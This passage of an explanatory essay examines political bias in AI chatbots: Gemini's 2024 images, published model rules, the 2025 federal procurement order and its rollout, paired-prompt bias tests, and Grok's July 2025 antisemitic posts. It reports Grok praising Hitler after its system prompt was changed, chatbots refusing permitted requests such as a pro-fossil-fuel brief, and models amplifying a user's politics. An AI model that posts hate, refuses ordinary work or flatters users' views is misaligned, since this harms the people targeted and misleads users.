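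Caution of this kind should apply equally to both sides, but in at least one case it didn't. Block and Reingold report that when asked whether Hitler or Musk was more dangerous, Gemini answered that the matter was "complex and requires careful consideration". Asked the same about Hitler and Barack Obama, it called the question "inappropriate and misleading". General caution does not explain the difference, which suggests a political slant. But this is only one pair of questions, chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, and critics shared the worst answers. A fair test would ask the model many such pairs of questions, several times each.

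Brin said Google hadn't fully understood why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and hadn't intended it to. He said anyone who tested ChatGPT or Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, deeply enough would also find answers that seemed far left. Brin had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. But if he was right about Grok, whose owner was among Gemini's loudest critics, the politics of Google's staff can't be the whole cause, and the text that all such models learn from becomes a more likely one. A former Google AI researcher instead told Block and Reingold that a model is "just a reflection of the people who trained it". Those people's views could enter a model through human feedback training, but the researcher did not identify any decision that had produced the disputed answers.

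Thompson's reason for abandoning the fear explanation is also weaker than it looks. A company that fears one set of critics much more than another will produce answers that lean toward the first set, even if nobody there believes them. *Gemini's voice* (2024) quotes a later article in which Herrman described Gemini as a character "pulled in so many different directions" that it didn't act like a human at all. That description fits nervous adjustments by many people better than a single doctrine, though it doesn't explain the consistency that Thompson saw.

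### Later events and the inquiries in Congress

Google's later record is some evidence that haste alone doesn't explain the release. In late 2025 Big Technology reported that Google was working faster and making fewer embarrassing mistakes, which insiders attributed to Pichai's tone after the errors of 2024 and to his organizational changes. In one of those errors, Google's AI suggested that people eat rocks. That had nothing to do with diversity, so Google could launch products carelessly without any political motive. The improvement had an exception in 2026, when the image tool in Google Earth lasted only one day.

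Internal documents would be better evidence than any of these inferences. In March 2024 the House Judiciary Committee asked Google's parent company, Alphabet, for documents about the inputs and content moderation behind Gemini's pictures, including any about promoting diversity. It also asked to interview Krawczyk and Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation team, according to a press release distributed by Public (2024). The committee suspected that federal officials had used Alphabet to suppress speech, which would make fear of the government part of the explanation. *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent* (Goba, 2025) reports that the committee subpoenaed Alphabet a year later for communications from or about the executive branch. Those messages might show outside pressure, but choosing between haste, conviction and fear would require the list of prompts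 that Google's testers tried before the launch and the replies to whoever warned them about overdiversification.

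## Whose values a chatbot should carry

Even if Google had fixed Gemini's images of German soldiers, it would still have needed a rule for how to depict a nurse in a corridor, and another for how to answer a user who asks whether taxes are too high. People disagree about who should set such rules. Some would leave them to each user, some to a market of competing models, and some to the company, as long as it publishes them. Since 2025 the U.S. government has also set conditions for the models it buys.

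### Leaving it to the user

Newton thought chatbots were too censorious, at least for adults, and wanted companies to loosen their guardrails. He argued that nobody blames Photoshop when someone uses it to draw an offensive picture, so a chatbot's maker shouldn't always be blamed for what a user requested. He also warned that people who can't get what they want from a cautious company will turn to a worse one. His example in Platformer was Gab, a right-wing platform that had launched 91 chatbots in about a month, with instructions to deny the Holocaust and call climate change a scam.

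The comparison with Photoshop works for refusals but not for the soldiers, because Photoshop users choose every face themselves, while an image generator has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. Newton's longer-term remedy, personalization, handles this better. OpenAI had just given ChatGPT a memory, which stores facts about a user for use in later answers. Gemini had nothing similar, so a user who only wanted pictures of one race had no way to tell it so. Newton expected chatbots to gradually show people more of what they want to see, "For better and for worse!"

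Worse, personalization can lead a chatbot to simply agree with a user's politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measured a version of this called user escalation, in which the model picks up the political stance in a prompt and amplifies it. This was one of the three most common forms of bias the company found in its own models. A model that also stored the user's earlier conversations would have more to amplify. Personalization also doesn't help when a picture is meant for other people. A teacher who wants a poster of a nurse may have no preference about how the nurse looks, and the pupils who see it every day haven't told the chatbot theirs.

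### An open market of models

Thompson accepted that Google and OpenAI may give their models any viewpoint they like, but he wanted an alternative for people who don't share it. In Stratechery he argued that any meaningful idea of freedom must allow "an open market of alternatives", by which he meant open-source models. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own machines and retune it, so no single company's employees can decide for everybody. The previous fall he had criticized President Biden's executive order on AI mainly for neglecting the technology's benefits. After Gemini he called that criticism incomplete, because governments also had to let open models flourish.

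Thompson's proposal doesn't require anyone to agree on what neutrality is, which is a great advantage. But the same market produces Gab's chatbots, which Newton described as the worst example imaginable. Thompson could reply that a few bad chatbots are better than having one company's views everywhere, and people who fear a monopoly more than they fear cranks will agree with him.

Competition has also done little to improve the defaults. In Balestri's test, the rival generators from Google and OpenAI both defaulted to showing white people. Models trained on similar pictures will probably have similar defaults, whichever company owns them. Many people also don't choose their model, because their school or employer has chosen it for them.

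### Letting the company decide, in public

The three companies most prominent in this dispute now publish how their models are supposed to behave. The first principle in Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* is that Gemini should follow the user's directions without conveying any opinion "unless you tell it to". In Google's examples, if Gemini is asked whether North or South Dakota is better, it should explain that people disagree and offer a range of information. If asked for arguments that the moon landing was fake, it should explain that the claim is false and then mention some popular arguments for it. If asked for a letter about how lower taxes help communities, it should just write the letter. Thompson complained in 2024 that Gemini wouldn't write a brief for fossil fuels, but under this policy it presumably should.

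OpenAI's much longer rules, called the Model Spec, rank instructions by authority. A small set of hard rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override comes first, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users. Most of the other rules are defaults, which apply when nobody has asked for anything else. Objectivity is a stricter default, which the model should give up only if a user or developer explicitly asks. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Google had made no such promise about Gemini when the pictures came out.

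Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote *Claude's constitution* primarily for the model and uses it in training, whereas OpenAI wrote its rules mainly for people to read. The constitution is the "final authority" on what Anthropic wants Claude to be, and the company promises to report where Claude's behavior differs from it.

OpenAI gives the best reason for publishing, which is that a public rule lets people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". In February 2024 nobody outside Google could do that. If Google had published a rule to vary people's ethnicity except in historical scenes, the soldiers would have been an obvious bug, and commentators would have had much less to argue about. If it had published the rule without the exception, someone would probably have pointed out the problem before the launch.

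A published rule is only useful if the model follows it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader. The researchers had people check the scoring guides, and they warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously because the test gives every prompt the same weight. The test also covers only text, so it would not have detected a fault like Gemini's.

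The more basic objection is that publication doesn't give anyone outside the company a vote. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and employees from many departments approve the final version. OpenAI collects public feedback but decides what to do with it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't say who has to approve changes to its document, though he thinks it is too early to make changes difficult. OpenAI argues that a model can't settle ethical trade-offs just by being more intelligent, so these choices will remain necessary as models improve.

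### The government as a customer

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, whose first example is the Gemini pictures. The order describes "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, though it doesn't name Google. It attributes these changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. That explanation is closer to Solana's account, in which Google trained a rewriting model on a long diversity statement, than to Google's, in which the tuning failed to allow for cases such as historical images.

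The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can satisfy that last condition by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents. Google could therefore have met it by publishing its rule on variety, but Gemini's images of soldiers would still have violated the requirement on historical accuracy.

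The case for the order is that any customer may specify what it wants to buy. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice truth to an agenda. When the Supreme Court warned in 2024 against a state imposing "its own vision of ideological balance," it was considering laws that bind private platforms. A buyer usually has more freedom than a regulator.

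But the order names only one ideology, which is an odd way to define neutrality. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump inviting all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", which goes well beyond setting rules for federal purchases. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with Biden's concern that careless AI would worsen discrimination. The order also counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI. Read literally, that covers any attempt to correct an image generator that shows nearly every nurse as a young white woman, but not the training data that caused the skew.

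Much of this was softened before it reached actual contracts. In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must get at least four things from a vendor: its rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guides for users, and a way to report bad outputs. For some uses they may also ask for system prompts, filters and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to adapt their procedures, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It applies to image generators only "where practicable", so it may not fully cover the kind of product that gave Trump his first example. Two weeks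 after the agencies' deadline, Merve Hickok objected in Lawfare that vendors could evaluate themselves and that existing contracts would get little scrutiny (Hickok, 2026).

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, first proposed stricter terms in March 2026. Its draft clause kept diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a prohibited dogma and let officials test models with benchmarks they didn't have to disclose. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *GSA's new AI clause* that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The government might consider a company's tests for racial bias ideological, even though state laws increasingly require them.

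After two rounds of comments, the GSA dropped most of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and that the ban on partisan judgments is gone. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University and whose reaction gave the article its title, thought the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she still didn't know what unsolicited ideological content meant and feared that officials could apply the label to whatever they disliked.

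The clause became mandatory on October 19, 2026, as a policy that stands until the GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. A day later, the Pentagon sent its own buyers contract templates for the two principles, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The Pentagon said compliance was mandatory but let each branch adapt the wording. The order is therefore in force in late 2026, but it mostly requires paperwork and reasonable efforts, backed by a vague right to test.

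### Can a model be neutral?

A picture can't avoid a disagreement by describing both sides, as a written answer sometimes can. An image of a nurse, for example, has to show some skin color, and a company that leaves that choice to the training data has still made a decision.

With text, it is hard to decide which questions have two sides. Google wants Gemini to give balanced answers about the Dakotas and firm ones about the moon landing, and few people would object. But OpenAI's test counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and many political disputes are about which viewpoints are legitimate. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* argues that including or omitting information is an editorial decision even when software makes it. The article adds that OpenAI loosened its rules just as people who had accused it of bias gained the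 power to punish it.

A model can't be neutral about everything, but it can still treat people equally in a narrower sense. If it writes a good essay for lower taxes, it should write an equally good one for higher taxes, and anyone can check whether it does without knowing what the right tax rate is. Block and Reingold's questions about Musk and Obama were a single paired test of this kind.

### The tests

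Anthropic ran a large test of this kind in November 2025, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of response, such as an essay, a story or a joke, from opposing political positions. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also recorded whether they acknowledged the other side and whether the tested model refused to answer.

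| Model | Tested with a system prompt? | Even-handed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is less reliable, because Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Gemini did best without one, so the missing prompt may not have hurt GPT-5, but Anthropic found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. Llama 4, which anyone can download, came last by a wide margin. Thompson's open market lets users retune a model but doesn't ensure that it starts out balanced.

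Using Claude as the grader seems to have made little difference, even though Claude was one of the models being graded. GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. However, models trained on similar text may share blind spots. The largest disagreement concerned Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. More grading won't resolve that disagreement, because it is about what fairness means. Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed definition. Its test also covers only single exchanges, mostly about American politics.

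A high score doesn't show that a model has no leaning, either. A model that argues well for both sides may still keep choosing the same one when a user insists on an answer.

OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier. It used about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

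That asymmetry is the most informative result, because OpenAI had no reason to want it. The scores themselves are hard to interpret, since even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any political bias, but that figure is low partly because most people don't ask about politics. If one answer in a hundred dealt with politics, the same figure would allow bias in up to 1% of the political ones. The test doesn't cover pictures or answers based on web searches, and it isn't independent, because OpenAI scored its own models against its own rules with its own grader.

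Both companies also had something to gain. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic stressed its neutrality while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". A month later, Vought's guidance listed tests with paired political prompts as an example of the evidence an agency might request.

In an independent study, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that participants overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. This supports Brin's remark that Gemini was not the only chatbot to lean left, but the study measured what people perceived, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who has the facts wrong. With a small change to the prompt, many of the models gave more neutral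 answers, which more people trusted. Hall suggests that companies could adjust their models to such ratings. They would have to choose carefully which questions to do this for, or they would end up flattering the average voter as a personalized chatbot might flatter each user.

### Grok in July 2025

Tuning can go wrong in either political direction, though the Gemini affair left many people with the impression that it goes wrong in only one. Musk had complained that Grok, xAI's chatbot, repeated what the mainstream media said. In early July 2025 xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok's account on X praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims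 and deleted posts.

In its apology a few days later, xAI blamed a separate update that had restored some old instructions for about 16 hours. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. Whichever instructions caused the problem, it arose much as Google's did. Somebody wrote a short rule with one kind of case in mind, and the model applied it to others. xAI need not have wanted Grok to praise Hitler, just as Google need not have wanted Gemini to depict Black Nazis. I think Grok's hateful posts were worse than Gemini's absurd soldiers, though.

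Trump signed his order 15 days after Grok's posts, but Grok isn't among the order's three examples of biased AI, which all involve left-leaning bias on race or gender. The order's truth-seeking principle would apply to Grok as much as to Gemini, so its wording is more even-handed than its examples.

Four months later, Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test. xAI may well have corrected the fault by then, but the test wouldn't necessarily have revealed it, because it uses single requests for essays and stories, while the account on X was replying to strangers in the middle of arguments.
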